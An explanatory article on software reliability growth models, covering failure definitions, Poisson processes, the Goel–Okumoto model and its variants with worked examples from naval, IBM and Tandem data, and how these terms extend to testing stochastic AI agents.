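# Software reliability growth models, operational profiles and AI agents

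## Faults, failures and failure rates in software

Software reliability engineering is the study of how often programs fail in use. It dates from the early 1970s, when engineers began fitting statistical curves, called software reliability growth models, to the times at which a program failed during testing, to try to predict how often it would fail afterwards. One of these, the Goel–Okumoto model of 1979, gives an estimate of how many faults remain in a program. Such estimates apply to real use only if the tests resembled it. John Musa of Bell Labs proposed describing real use with an operational profile, a list of the things users ask a system to do and the probability of each.

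Engineers developed these methods using conventional programs, which give the same output whenever they get the same input in the same state. AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks over many steps, may act differently when given the same task twice, and their developers often replace the underlying model. Whether the methods still give usable numbers for agents depends on exactly what they measure, and several of the terms have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

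### The basic terms

A failure is an event in which a system does not deliver the required service. A fault is a defect in the system that causes a failure when certain inputs or states activate it. For example, a programmer might write an invoicing program that handles orders of up to 99 lines and drops any further lines. That limit is a fault, and it is in the code from the day the programmer writes it. A failure occurs only when a customer places a longer order and the invoice omits some of the goods, which may never happen.

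The meaning of "fault" varies between authors. *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, has an extra step in the chain: a human error produces a defect, the defect may lead to a "fault" while the program runs, and the fault may lead to a failure. When a network loses a packet and resends it without the user noticing, there has been a fault in this sense but no failure. Most of the reliability literature uses "fault" for what the slides call a defect.

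Authors also disagree about how to define a failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, judge failure against the written specification, which they treat as a list of allowed pairs of input and output. If an input is not on the list, the program may do anything, even run forever, without failing. Musa, in an early survey, *Software Reliability Modeling*, counts any "unacceptable" departure from proper operation as a failure and lets the customer decide what is unacceptable. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, prefer to define failure by the system's effect on its user, since many programs have vague or unwritten requirements and people still need to know how far to trust them. Whichever definition they choose, testers need an oracle, a procedure that decides whether an outcome counts as a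 failure. For example, a clerk who compares each invoice with the order is an oracle. The clerk will sometimes overlook a missing line, so the record of failures can be inaccurate.

A demand is one complete request or task put to the system, such as one order. To calculate a failure rate, engineers divide the number of failures by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which they counted them, such as 10,000 orders or 300 hours of running. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. If two orders in every 10,000 have more than 99 lines, the invoice program has a failure intensity of two per 10,000 orders. Reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a stated exposure under stated conditions. For the next 1,000 orders, the program's reliability is 0.9998 to the power of 1,000, or about 82%.

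The words "under stated conditions" matter because a program's reliability depends on how it is used. A builders' merchant whose orders exceed 99 lines one time in fifty will find the program intolerable, while a florist whose orders never do will find it perfect, although both run the same code. Zhao (2026) bases the whole argument of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* on this old observation about software.

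The unit of exposure depends on the system. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor acts only when the plant gets into a dangerous state, so engineers set its reliability target per demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the target for the Sizewell B reactor in England as one failure in 1,000 demands. Flight-control software runs continuously, and its target is a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Musa argued for measuring exposure in processor time instead of calendar time, because a program can fail only while it is running, and calendar time includes periods when it is idle.

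### Why a deterministic program needs probabilities

Littlewood and Strigini report that newcomers often ask why software reliability should involve probabilities, since a program without faults will never fail, and in a program with faults, whatever caused a failure once will cause it every time. Hardware is different because its parts wear out and break at random.

Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, gives two reasons why the next software failure is unpredictable, either of which is enough on its own. Nobody knows which inputs will make the program fail, since programmers would repair it if they did, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Even a shop that knows about the 99-line limit can't predict when a customer will order 140 items. If it had next month's orders but didn't know about the limit, it couldn't predict which of them would go wrong. Zhao uses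 the statistical terms epistemic uncertainty for the first reason, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty for the second, which comes from chance in the world.

Engineers often call software failures "systematic" to distinguish them from the "random" failures of hardware. Littlewood and Strigini think this label is misleading. A fault does produce failures systematically, since the same input in the same state gives the same result. But users encounter failures at irregular intervals, and the mathematics of hardware reliability describes that sequence just as well. Software failures are also less deterministic in practice. Littlewood points out that some depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing, which makes them hard to reproduce.

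Repair adds further uncertainty, because a fix may not work or may introduce a new fault. Even after a perfect fix, nobody knows how often the old fault would have caused a failure.

### The Poisson process

For events that arrive at irregular moments, statisticians use a model called the Poisson process. In its simplest form the events have a constant average rate, written λ, and the number that falls in one stretch of exposure has no bearing on the number in the next. The probability of exactly *n* failures in an exposure of length *t* is then

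$$P(n) = \frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where λ*t* is the expected number of failures. Setting *n* to zero leaves e^(−λ*t*), the probability of no failure at all, which is the reliability. The RIT slides give as a sample target a failure intensity of four per 100,000 hours. A system that just meets it and runs all year (8,760 hours) has an expected 0.35 failures, and so about a 70% chance of getting through the year without one. The invoice program gives the same 82% by this formula as by the multiplication above, because a long run of independent demands, each with a small chance of failure, behaves almost exactly like a Poisson process.

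A constant failure rate suits a program when neither its code nor the way people use it changes. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If one customer sends the same oversized order repeatedly for an afternoon, the failures cluster, and a run of days without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than the formula implies.

During testing, programmers repair what they find, so the failure intensity should fall. This fall is what engineers mean by reliability growth. To describe it they let the rate vary with the exposure so far, writing λ(*t*), and the model becomes a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. The expected number of failures up to *t* is now the area under the curve of λ, written *m*(*t*), and it takes the place of λ*t*:

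$$P(n) = \frac{m(t)^n}{n!}\,e^{-m(t)}, \qquad m(t)=\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds$$

What remains is to choose the shape of the curve, and many growth models are proposals for that shape.

Littlewood applied one growth model to failure data from the testing and debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. The estimated failure rate fell from about 12.5 failures an hour to about 3.4.

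### Debug testing and operational testing

In debug testing, testers choose inputs to cause failures, so that programmers can find and remove the faults. In operational testing, they estimate reliability by drawing inputs with the frequencies of real use and, as Frankl and colleagues describe it, waiting for failures to occur without trying to provoke them.

A debug tester given the invoice program would try an empty order, a negative quantity and a very long order, and would probably find the 99-line limit within a morning. An operational tester who draws orders at random from last year's files would need about 5,000 of them, on average, to find it. But after 10,000 orders and two failures, the operational tester has a rough estimate of the failure intensity, while the debug tester knows that the fault existed but not how often customers would have encountered it.

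This does not make operational testing the better way to improve a program. Frankl and colleagues compare the methods by the program's reliability after programmers have repaired every failure found in testing, whereas earlier studies mostly used the chance of finding at least one failure. The two measures can favor different methods, because when a program has several separate faults, the method that finds failures most readily may find trivial ones and miss the damaging ones. Debug testing does well when testers guess the likely faults correctly. Operational testing tends to find the most frequent failures first, provided the inputs are representative. Frankl and colleagues give cases in which each method does better, but no general verdict.

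The Cleanroom development method generally did without debug testing. Frankl and colleagues say this idea profoundly disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software. One critic, Beizer, wrote that it led to "false confidence".

Testers can sometimes use one set of tests both to find faults and to estimate reliability. They can over-sample the cases likely to fail, then weight each result by how often the case occurs in use, provided they know the sampling probabilities and leave no part of real use untested. Without such a correction, a suite of hard cases gives no failure rate. According to Zhao, this applies to many of the benchmarks used to rank language models, which consist of difficult, hand-picked tasks and are therefore closer to debug testing than to reliability testing.

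### Adams's study of IBM software

A 1984 study by E. N. Adams showed how much the difference between counting faults and measuring reliability matters. Using problem reports for nine large IBM software products, Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. The ranges below come from Littlewood's reprint of the results for all nine products. The last column is each class's share of the faults in the first product multiplied by the rate at which one such fault causes failures, expressed as a share of the total.

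| Average use before one such fault causes a failure | Share of faults (range over nine products) | Share of failures (first product) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 31–34% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 27–29% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 18–20% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 9–13% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 4–7% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2–3% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 0.3–1.5% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0–1.1% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use. Five thousand customers running the product all year accumulate that much use, so faults this rare can still turn up. In the first product, the two classes of faults that caused failures most often contained less than 2% of the faults but accounted for about two thirds of the failures. The percentages are Adams's estimates and the classes are coarse, so the shares are only approximate, but the imbalance is far too large to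 come from rounding.

Zhao gives an example comparing very rare faults with frequent ones. A 5,000-year fault contributes 1/5,000 of a failure per year, so removing 100 of them prevents 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 1/5 = 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many. Any of the hundred repairs may also introduce a new fault, and if just one introduced a five-year fault, the program would fail more often than before the repairs.

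Active faults tend to cause failures early in testing, and programmers remove them first. Later repairs therefore tend to reduce the failure rate less than earlier ones.

The number of faults in a program is poorly defined. In practice, people identify a fault by the change that fixed the failure, and many different changes would have fixed it. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore report different faults, and different numbers of them. The paper by Frankl and colleagues, which makes this point, instead uses "failure regions", the sets of inputs that fail before a given change and succeed after it.

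Fault counts can also be misleading. In *Software Metrics and Risk*, Fenton and Neil (1999) describe a case study of a very large system in which the modules with the most faults before release tended to show very few afterwards, while the modules with the most faults after release had shown none before. They attribute this to testing effort and use, since the modules with many early faults had mostly been tested hard, and a module that nobody runs will never fail, however many faults it contains.

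### Stochastic agents and their configurations

A stochastic agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps and may act differently when given the same task again. It is built around a large language model, which takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The surrounding software then samples, meaning it picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can give different outputs. The developer's settings determine how far the choice may stray from the most likely fragment.

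The prompt is the text given to the model, including the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Tools are other programs the agent can call, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system, and memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier steps or tasks. At each step the model produces an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the input to the next step. An agent asked to bill the customer with 140 items might open the whole order file on one attempt and only its first page on another, and everything after that would differ.

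The earlier terms also apply to AI agents, but each requires more decisions. One demand might be a whole conversation about a disputed bill, which Zhao would end when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a person or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a fixed length. Exposure could be measured in tasks, tool calls or hours. To decide whether an agent has failed, an assessor has to check its actions as well as its final answer, because an agent that sends a correct invoice but deletes the customer's record along the way has failed. The oracle is often a human reviewer or a second language model. Human reviewers disagree with one another, and models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own.

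A configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompt, tools, memory and settings under test. Changing any of these creates a new configuration, even if the change is only an extra sentence in the developer's instructions or permission to issue refunds. Small edits to a prompt can have large effects. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

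Some configuration changes happen without any decision by the developer. The company behind a search tool may update it overnight, and an agent that writes to its own memory alters its configuration as it works, so a tester who wants to keep the configuration fixed has to restore the same memory before every task. A shift in who uses the agent changes the operational profile, and a shift in how the judge scores it changes the oracle, but neither changes the configuration. Zhao advises assessors to record these changes separately, since each can invalidate a different part of the evidence.

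## How reliability growth models estimate remaining faults

Engineers have proposed over 200 software reliability models, according to Li, Dohi and Okamura in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Proportional Intensity-based Software Reliability Models with Covariates*. Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the simplest in 1979. It has two unknown quantities, and many other models differ from it in just one or two assumptions. Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, in *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, call it one of the most influential models of its type.

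### The five assumptions

Suppose testers run a program for an exposure *t*, in days or in hours of processor time, and programmers repair the faults that come to light. The Goel–Okumoto model then rests on five assumptions:

1. The numbers of failures in separate periods are independent of one another, and each follows a Poisson distribution.
2. If testing went on forever, the expected total number of failures would be a finite number, *a*.
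3. Every remaining fault is equally likely to show itself at any moment, at a constant rate *b* per fault.
4. Programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and they never introduce a new one.
5. The test inputs resemble those of real use.

Under Assumption 1, failures follow a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. Once *a* and *b* are known, the number of failures in one week of testing does not help predict the number in the next.

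Under assumption 4, each fault causes exactly one failure, so *a* is also the expected number of faults in the program at the start. If *a* is 34, the actual number could easily be 29 or 40, because a Poisson count with a mean of 34 has a standard deviation of nearly six.

Assumption 3 is the most doubtful. In Adams's IBM data, a fault in the most active class caused failures about 3,000 times as often as a fault in the least active class. Engineers need Assumption 5 to forecast failures in service from the curve, but not to fit the curve to test results.

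### From the assumptions to the curve

After an exposure *t*, the expected number of failures is *m*(*t*), so the expected number of faults remaining is *a* − *m*(*t*). Each of these causes failures at the rate *b*, so the failure intensity is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = b\,\bigl(a - m(t)\bigr), \qquad m(0)=0$$

To solve this, write *r*(*t*) for the number remaining, *a* − *m*(*t*). Whenever *m* goes up, *r* goes down by the same amount, so *r* shrinks at the rate *b* × *r*. Anything that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, as a radioactive sample does. Since *r* starts at *a*, the expected number of residual faults is

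$$r(t) = a\,e^{-bt}$$

The other two curves follow from it:

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt}), \qquad \lambda(t) = a\,b\,e^{-bt}$$

The failure intensity λ is always *b* times the number of residual faults, and both halve every 0.69/*b* units of exposure.

Li and colleagues derive the same curve in another way. The program starts with a random number of faults, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean *a*, and each fault appears after a random time. If these times are exponentially distributed with rate *b*, a fault has probability 1 − e^(−*bt*) of appearing by time *t*, and multiplying by *a* gives *m*(*t*). Oddly, the number of faults found and the number remaining are independent in this version of the model, so if *a* and *b* are known, finding five more faults than expected does not mean that fewer are left.

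To get the reliability over a further period *x* after testing for a period *T*, take the expected number of failures between *T* and *T* + *x* and apply the Poisson formula for zero events. Huang, Lyu and Kuo, in *A Unified Scheme of Some Nonhomogenous Poisson Process Models for Software Reliability*, give the general form, which for this model becomes

$$R(x \mid T) = e^{-[m(T+x)-m(T)]} = \exp\!\left[-a\,e^{-bT}\,(1-e^{-bx})\right]$$

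The quantity in the exponent is the number of residual faults multiplied by the chance that each one causes a failure within the period *x*.

### Estimating *a* and *b*

Engineers usually estimate *a* and *b* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded failure times most probable. Suppose testers saw *n* failures at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ during a test period of length *T*. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, give the logarithm of the likelihood for any model of this type as the sum of ln λ(*t*ᵢ) over the failures, minus *m*(*T*). For the Goel–Okumoto curve this is

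$$\ln L = n\ln a + n\ln b - b\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i - a\,(1-e^{-bT})$$

At the maximum, a small change in either *a* or *b* makes no difference to ln *L*. Setting the slope with respect to *a* to zero gives

$$a = \frac{n}{1-e^{-bT}}$$

which makes the fitted curve pass through the observed total, so that *m*(*T*) = *n*. Setting the slope with respect to *b* to zero and substituting this value of *a* gives

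$$\frac{1}{b} - \frac{T}{e^{bT}-1} = \bar t$$

where *t̄* is the mean of the failure times, counted from the start of testing. No formula gives *b* directly, so a computer finds it by trial.

This equation does not always have a solution. When *b* is very small, the left side is close to *T*/2 − *bT*²/12, and it falls steadily towards zero as *b* increases. It can therefore take any value strictly between zero and *T*/2, so a finite estimate exists only if the mean failure time is less than half the test period.

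If failures arrived at a constant rate, their times would average about half the test period. An earlier average means that failures became less frequent, which in the model happens because faults are running out. If the average is at the halfway point or later, the likelihood keeps increasing as *b* shrinks and *a* grows, with the product *ab* approaching *n*/*T*. The best fit is then a constant failure rate from an infinite number of faults. If the average is only slightly before halfway, the estimated number of faults is finite but can be very large.

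Researchers at Bell Labs looked for a better estimation method. *Estimating the number of faults in a software program using an exponential model*, a 1987 memorandum, describes their attempts with maximum likelihood, a simple Bayesian estimator and a jackknife, which repeats the calculation with observations left out. They concluded that failed or biased estimates are probably inherent in the exponential model, but could not prove this.

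*On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001), also from Bell Labs, proves that the estimates need not converge to the true values of *a* and *b*, however long the test lasts. A program with a finite number of faults can produce only a finite number of failures, so the data eventually run out. Even finding every fault would reveal only how many this program had, which is a single draw from a distribution with mean *a*. This matters less for estimating how many faults remain, since that number is close to zero after a long enough test.

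### The Naval Tactical Data System

Goel and Okumoto's 1979 paper applies the model to failures in the Naval Tactical Data System, a real-time system that ran on several computers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Quantitative Software Reliability Analysis of Computer Codes Relevant to Nuclear Safety*, a 1981 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reprints the failure data. Testers found 26 faults in the 250 days of the checkout phase. The failure times, measured from the start of the phase, add up to 2,492 days, so their mean is 95.8 days. A finite estimate exists because this mean is less than 125 days, half the length of the phase.

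Solving the equations gives *b* = 0.00579 per day and *a* = 34.0, which match the paper's figures. The estimated number of remaining faults is therefore 34 − 26 = 8. The failure intensity on day 250 is 8 × 0.00579, or about 0.046 failures per day, which is about one failure every 22 days.

The chance that a given fault causes a failure within 30 days is 1 − e^(−0.174), or 16%. With eight faults, the expected number of failures is 1.27, so the chance of 30 days without a failure is e^(−1.27), or about 28%.

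The estimate of eight would have been very different a little earlier. The table below shows the results of solving the same equations after each of the last six failures.

| Failures so far | Day | Mean failure time, as a share of the test period | Estimated total, *a* | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 116 | 59% | no finite estimate | – |
| 22 | 149 | 48.5% | 134 | 112 |
| 23 | 156 | 48.7% | 155 | 132 |
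| 24 | 247 | 34% | 27 | 3 |
| 25 | 249 | 36% | 30 | 5 |
| 26 | 250 | 38% | 34 | 8 |

On day 156, the model estimated that 132 faults remained. Only one failure occurred in the next 91 days, at the end of that period, and the estimate dropped to three. Two more failures in the following three days raised it to eight.

The system failed eight more times after the checkout phase, during a test phase, a period of use and another test phase. This brought the total to 34, exactly as estimated, but the timing matched less well. The first of these failures came after 87 days, and under the model there was only about a 4% chance of waiting that long. By the end of the first test phase, there had been five new failures in 290 days, compared with an expected 6.5. Users met one failure in 258 days, compared with an expected 1.2. The last test phase had two failures in 51 days, compared with an expected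 number of less than 0.1.

Argonne National Laboratory took this last burst as a sign that a new phase of testing tends to find faults faster, even in a released program. Testers starting a new phase probably try different inputs, in which case *b* is not constant. The record ends with those two failures, so the program may have contained more than the 34 faults found.

### Deciding when to stop testing

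Managers can use the fitted curve to decide when to release a program. Suppose it costs *c*₁ to repair a fault during testing, *c*₂ to repair one after release, and *c*₃ to test for one more day. Testing for another day exposes about λ(*t*) faults, and for each of them it saves *c*₂ − *c*₁. Testing is therefore worth continuing until λ(*t*)(*c*₂ − *c*₁) falls to *c*₃. With the Goel–Okumoto intensity, that happens at

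$$t^* = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\frac{a\,b\,(c_2-c_1)}{c_3}$$

Suppose a repair on the naval system cost $100 before release and $15,000 after, and a day of testing cost $500. The rule would be to test for another 56 days and then release the program with nearly six faults expected to remain, because finding them would cost more than it saved.

How well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied it to a record of 397 faults, refitting the model at regular intervals as a manager would have to. The rule first indicated release at 30,500 units of time. In hindsight, the cheapest release time was 79,397 units, and releasing at 30,500 would have cost about 21% more. This calculation assumes that the software had no faults beyond the 397 known ones.

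Argonne National Laboratory found that the models' estimated totals were usually only slightly larger than the number of faults already detected, at any stage of testing. It advised against using the estimated number of remaining faults to decide when to stop testing, and suggested a measure such as the average number of days between failures.

### Why the count tends to be too low

The clearest case in the Argonne report is the command and control system in Littlewood's example. Nine programmers wrote its 21,700 instructions, and it failed 136 times in testing. Argonne fitted the Goel–Okumoto model to the first 50 failures, then the first 100, then all 136.

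| Failures used | Estimated total | Estimated remaining | Further failures in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 11 | 86 |
| 100 | 107 | 7 | 36 |
| 136 | 143 | 7 | record ends |

After 50 failures, the model estimated that 11 faults remained, but at least 86 more failures followed. Meanwhile, the estimate of *b* fell from 0.00017 per second to 0.00003. If every fault were equally likely to cause a failure, as assumption 3 requires, *b* would have stayed roughly the same. One would expect this drop if the active faults appeared first and the remaining ones were harder to trigger.

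Suppose a program has 20 active faults, each with a failure rate of 0.05 a day, and 100 quiet ones, each with a rate of 0.001 a day. After 60 days, testers should have found 19 active faults and about six quiet ones, 25 in all. If the failure times match those expected from this mixture, the Goel–Okumoto model estimates 28 faults in total, leaving three. In fact, 95 remain, nearly all of them quiet. The estimate is too low because most of the failures so far came from the active faults, and the curve of cumulative failures levels off as those run out.

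The model's estimate of the failure intensity is much better than its estimate of the remaining faults, which is wrong by a factor of thirty. The model gives 0.115 failures a day, and the true figure is 0.144, so a forecast for the next week would be about 20% too low. The forecast gets worse further ahead. Over the next 60 days, the model predicts 2.8 failures, and the true expected number is 6.4.

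### Models that change an assumption

Other modelers have replaced one or more of the five assumptions. In a thesis, Abdel Ghaly (1986) compared several models on real failure records and found that none could be trusted to work everywhere, so the choice of model depends on which assumption fits the program. The models below all keep assumption 5.

| Model | Assumptions changed | Replacement | Estimates remaining faults? |
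|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | 1, 2 | A fixed number of faults; the failure rate drops by an equal step at each repair | Yes |
| Musa's basic execution time | None | Exposure is processor time; *b* depends on the program's size and speed | Yes |
| Musa–Okumoto | 2, 3 | Each failure lowers the intensity by the same proportion, and failures never run out | No |
| Littlewood | 3 | Each fault has its own rate | Yes |
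| Littlewood–Verrall | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The rate after each repair is random and may go up | No |
| Goel–Okumoto imperfect debugging | 1, 2, 4 | A fixed number of faults; some repairs fail | Yes |
| S-shaped curves | 3 | The rate per fault starts low and rises | Yes |

Gokhale and colleagues credit the Jelinski–Moranda model, which dates from 1972, as the first software reliability model. In the model, a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, *N*, and each adds φ to the failure rate until it is repaired. One fault is repaired after each failure, so the rate before the *i*th failure is φ(*N* − *i* + 1). If *N* is 34 and φ is 0.0058 per day, the rate starts at about 0.2 failures per day and drops by 0.0058 with each repair.

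This rate stays level between failures. In the 87 failure-free days after the naval system's checkout phase, it would have stayed at 0.046 a day, while the Goel–Okumoto intensity would have fallen to 0.028. Failure counts in separate periods are also no longer independent, because if there are 34 faults and 30 are found by June, only four are left for the rest of the year. In practice, the change has little effect on the fault count. On the record of 136 failures, Argonne's two sets of estimates never differed by more than two faults.

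Musa's basic execution time model has the same exponential curve as Goel and Okumoto's, but *t* is processor time. Musa also split *b* into two factors, *f* and *K*. *f* is the computer's speed, in instructions per second, divided by the number of instructions in the program. This is how many times per second the computer could run through the whole program from start to finish.

*K*, the fault exposure ratio, converts this into failures per fault. It accounts for faulty code often running without causing a failure. For example, the invoice program applies its 99-line limit to every order but fails only on the long ones. If engineers know *K* from similar projects, they can estimate *b* before testing begins. A program half as long on the same computer would have twice the value of *b*.

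Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model drops the idea that failures run out. If λ₀ is the failure intensity at the start, τ the processor time and θ a constant, then

$$m(\tau) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(\lambda_0\theta\tau + 1), \qquad \lambda(\tau) = \frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_0\theta\tau+1} = \lambda_0\,e^{-\theta m(\tau)}$$

In the last expression, each failure and its repair lower the intensity by about the same percentage, so early repairs reduce it more than later ones. Suppose the intensity starts at 10 failures an hour and θ is 0.05, a reduction of about 5% per failure. The expected number of failures then reaches 20 after 3.4 hours, 40 after 13 hours, 100 after 295 hours and 200 after about five years of continuous running.

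The model assumes that failures get rarer but never stop, so it doesn't estimate how many faults remain, though it still gives a failure intensity. For a program with very many rare faults like those in Adams's data, this may be more realistic than a curve that levels off.

Littlewood's model keeps a finite number of faults but lets each have its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution. According to Gokhale and colleagues, if the distribution has parameters α and β, the faults that have not appeared after time τ have an average failure rate of α/(β + τ). This average falls as testing goes on, so later repairs have less effect in this model too.

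Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model also allows for repairs that make a program worse. After each repair, the program's new failure rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution. As repairs accumulate, the distribution shifts towards lower rates, but any draw may be higher than the one before.

For example, suppose the distribution has a shape parameter of 2 and a repair raises the expected time to the next failure from 10 hours to 12. There is still a 43% chance that the true failure rate went up. Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the chance of running for the first 10 hours without a failure. Before the repair, that chance is 25%, compared with 37% for a program with a known constant rate and the same 10-hour average. The model does not include a count of faults. Argonne fitted it and four other models to the first 100 failures of the 136-failure record, and it gave the most cautious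 estimate of reliability.

Goel and Okumoto relaxed the assumption of perfect repair in another model, where each repair has only a certain probability of removing its fault. If nine repairs in ten succeed, 34 faults will cause about 38 failures before they are all removed.

Goel and Okumoto also looked at how often repairs introduce new faults. They analysed a control system for a land-based radar, built by Raytheon, in which 22 of the 999 errors found over 22 months came from earlier repairs. This 2% share would hardly change the estimated number of faults, but Argonne National Laboratory warned that the share could be higher in large programs whose parts exchange a lot of data.

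S-shaped models deal with testing that starts slowly. In the Goel–Okumoto model, the failure intensity is highest on the first day. In practice, testers may need time to learn a program, and they may report a fault some time after its first failure. In the delayed S-shaped model, the team must first detect a fault and then isolate it. If each stage takes a random time with the same rate *b*, the expected number found is

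$$m(t) = a\left[1-(1+bt)\,e^{-bt}\right]$$

The intensity starts at zero, rises until *t* = 1/*b* and then falls.

Another version, the inflected S-shaped model, accounts for faults that hide other faults. For example, while the invoice program has its 99-line limit, nobody would notice if it also miscalculated the total on the fourth page. In this model, only a fraction *r* of the faults can cause failures at the start, and repairs uncover the rest. If *r* is 1, the model becomes the Goel–Okumoto model.

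The choice of curve can matter more than the data. The Goel–Okumoto model gives no finite estimate from the first 21 failures of the naval system because they came too late, at a mean time of 59% of the test period. The delayed S-shaped model allows for a slow start and needs a mean below two thirds of the period, so it can use the same failures, and it estimates about 58 faults in total.

On day 250, after 26 failures, the Goel–Okumoto model estimated that eight faults remained, and the delayed S-shaped model estimated 1.5. Eight more failures followed, even though the S-shaped model had fit the first 26 failure times better. Both models have two unknowns, and the S-shaped model made those failure times about six times as probable as the Goel–Okumoto model did.

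## How accurate the predictions have been, and how much testing a claim needs

A growth model with two parameters can usually fit the failures in a test record closely, but a close fit is weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate. On the naval data, the delayed S-shaped curve fit better than the Goel–Okumoto curve but gave the worse forecast. To test the models, researchers have to compare their forecasts with failures not used in the fitting.

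### Forecasting the next failure

Nobody ever learns exactly how many faults remained in a program, so forecasts of that number are hard to check. Forecasts of the time until the next failure are much easier to check. A researcher fits the model to the first 23 failures, say, and forecasts the wait until the 24th. When the 24th occurs, the researcher compares the actual wait with the forecast, adds the failure to the data and does the same for the 25th. A record of 136 failures yields more than a hundred of these one-step-ahead forecasts.

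Each forecast is a set of probabilities, so it takes a run of surprising waits, rather than just one, to prove a model wrong. After the naval system's 23rd failure, the fitted Goel–Okumoto model expected about one failure a week. The next failure came 91 days later, and the model had given a wait that long a chance of less than 1 in 100,000. After refitting, it gave a 5.5% chance of a failure within two days, and one occurred on the second day. It then gave less than a 4% chance of a failure within one day, and one occurred that day. If a model is right, the chances it gave of each failure occurring by the time it did should be spread evenly between 0 and 100% over a long record. If they bunch near zero, failures keep arriving sooner than the model expects, and its forecasts are too optimistic.

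*Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) found that different models could give very different predictions of future reliability. It offered techniques for finding the most suitable model for each program, rather than trying to name one that was best in general. According to *Selecting the Best Reliability Model to Predict Residual Defects* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetrò, 2015), the 1986 comparison covered ten models and five measures of predictive quality, and the best model depended on the measure used.

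Forecasters can also use a model's past errors to correct its later predictions. Littlewood (1989), in *Forecasting Software Reliability*, showed that this recalibration improves accuracy in certain circumstances. Suppose a model repeatedly gave a 20% chance that the next failure would arrive within a certain time, but it did so in 40% of cases. The forecaster would then read the model's next 20% as 40%. This works only while the model keeps making the same kind of error, and a new phase of testing could easily change that.

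One-step-ahead forecasts also cover only a short period, while a manager usually wants to know about the first year in service. In the earlier example with active and quiet faults, the forecast was less accurate over longer periods.

### Tandem's four releases

Few companies have published reliability forecasts alongside the results after release. One that did was Tandem Computers, which sold machines to businesses that needed continuous service. In *Software Reliability Growth Models*, Wood (1996) fitted the Goel–Okumoto curve to weekly fault counts from the final testing of four Tandem releases, measuring exposure in processor time. He counted only faults that customers would call major or critical. To protect confidential figures, he rescaled the data so that the first release had 100 faults in testing.

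| Release | Faults found in testing | Predicted residual faults | Faults found in the first year after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four predictions were very close, but the one for Release 2 was eight times too high. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so many of its faults may have had no chance to cause a failure. Release 3 was a slightly extended version of Release 2, and their testing overlapped, so Wood treated the two as one program that received new code partway through testing. The combined prediction was 33 faults, and 28 were found.

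These results are less impressive as forecasts than they look, because Wood adjusted the method for different releases. For Release 4, he added testing hours from other groups that were reporting many of the faults. He says he made these changes during testing, when the differences between releases were already visible, but he acknowledges that no single method captured all the variation.

To estimate *a* and *b*, he also chose a form of least squares, which fits the curve as closely as possible to the cumulative weekly counts. He preferred it partly because its predictions agreed slightly better with the faults found in the field. Maximum likelihood would have predicted 22 residual faults for Release 1 and 20 for Release 4, instead of 33 and 10. The reported accuracy is therefore partly due to hindsight.

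The choice of model mattered even more. Wood fitted nine models to Release 1, and by the end of testing their predictions ranged from 2 to 362 residual faults.

| Model fitted to Release 1 | Predicted residual faults (34 found) |
|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 2 |
| Yamada Rayleigh (S-shaped) | 11 |
| Gompertz (S-shaped) | 12 |
| Goel–Okumoto, and two variants of it | 33 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 60 |
| Yamada exponential | 113 |
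| Littlewood (listed as Pareto) | 362 |

Littlewood's model gives each fault its own failure rate, which is more realistic than Goel and Okumoto's single rate, but its prediction was ten times too high, possibly because the extra flexibility makes the total harder to estimate from 100 faults. The Musa–Okumoto figure is only a rough guide because that model has no finite total. Wood had to take a number from its curve at the point where the Goel–Okumoto model predicted that testing would have found 90% of the remaining faults.

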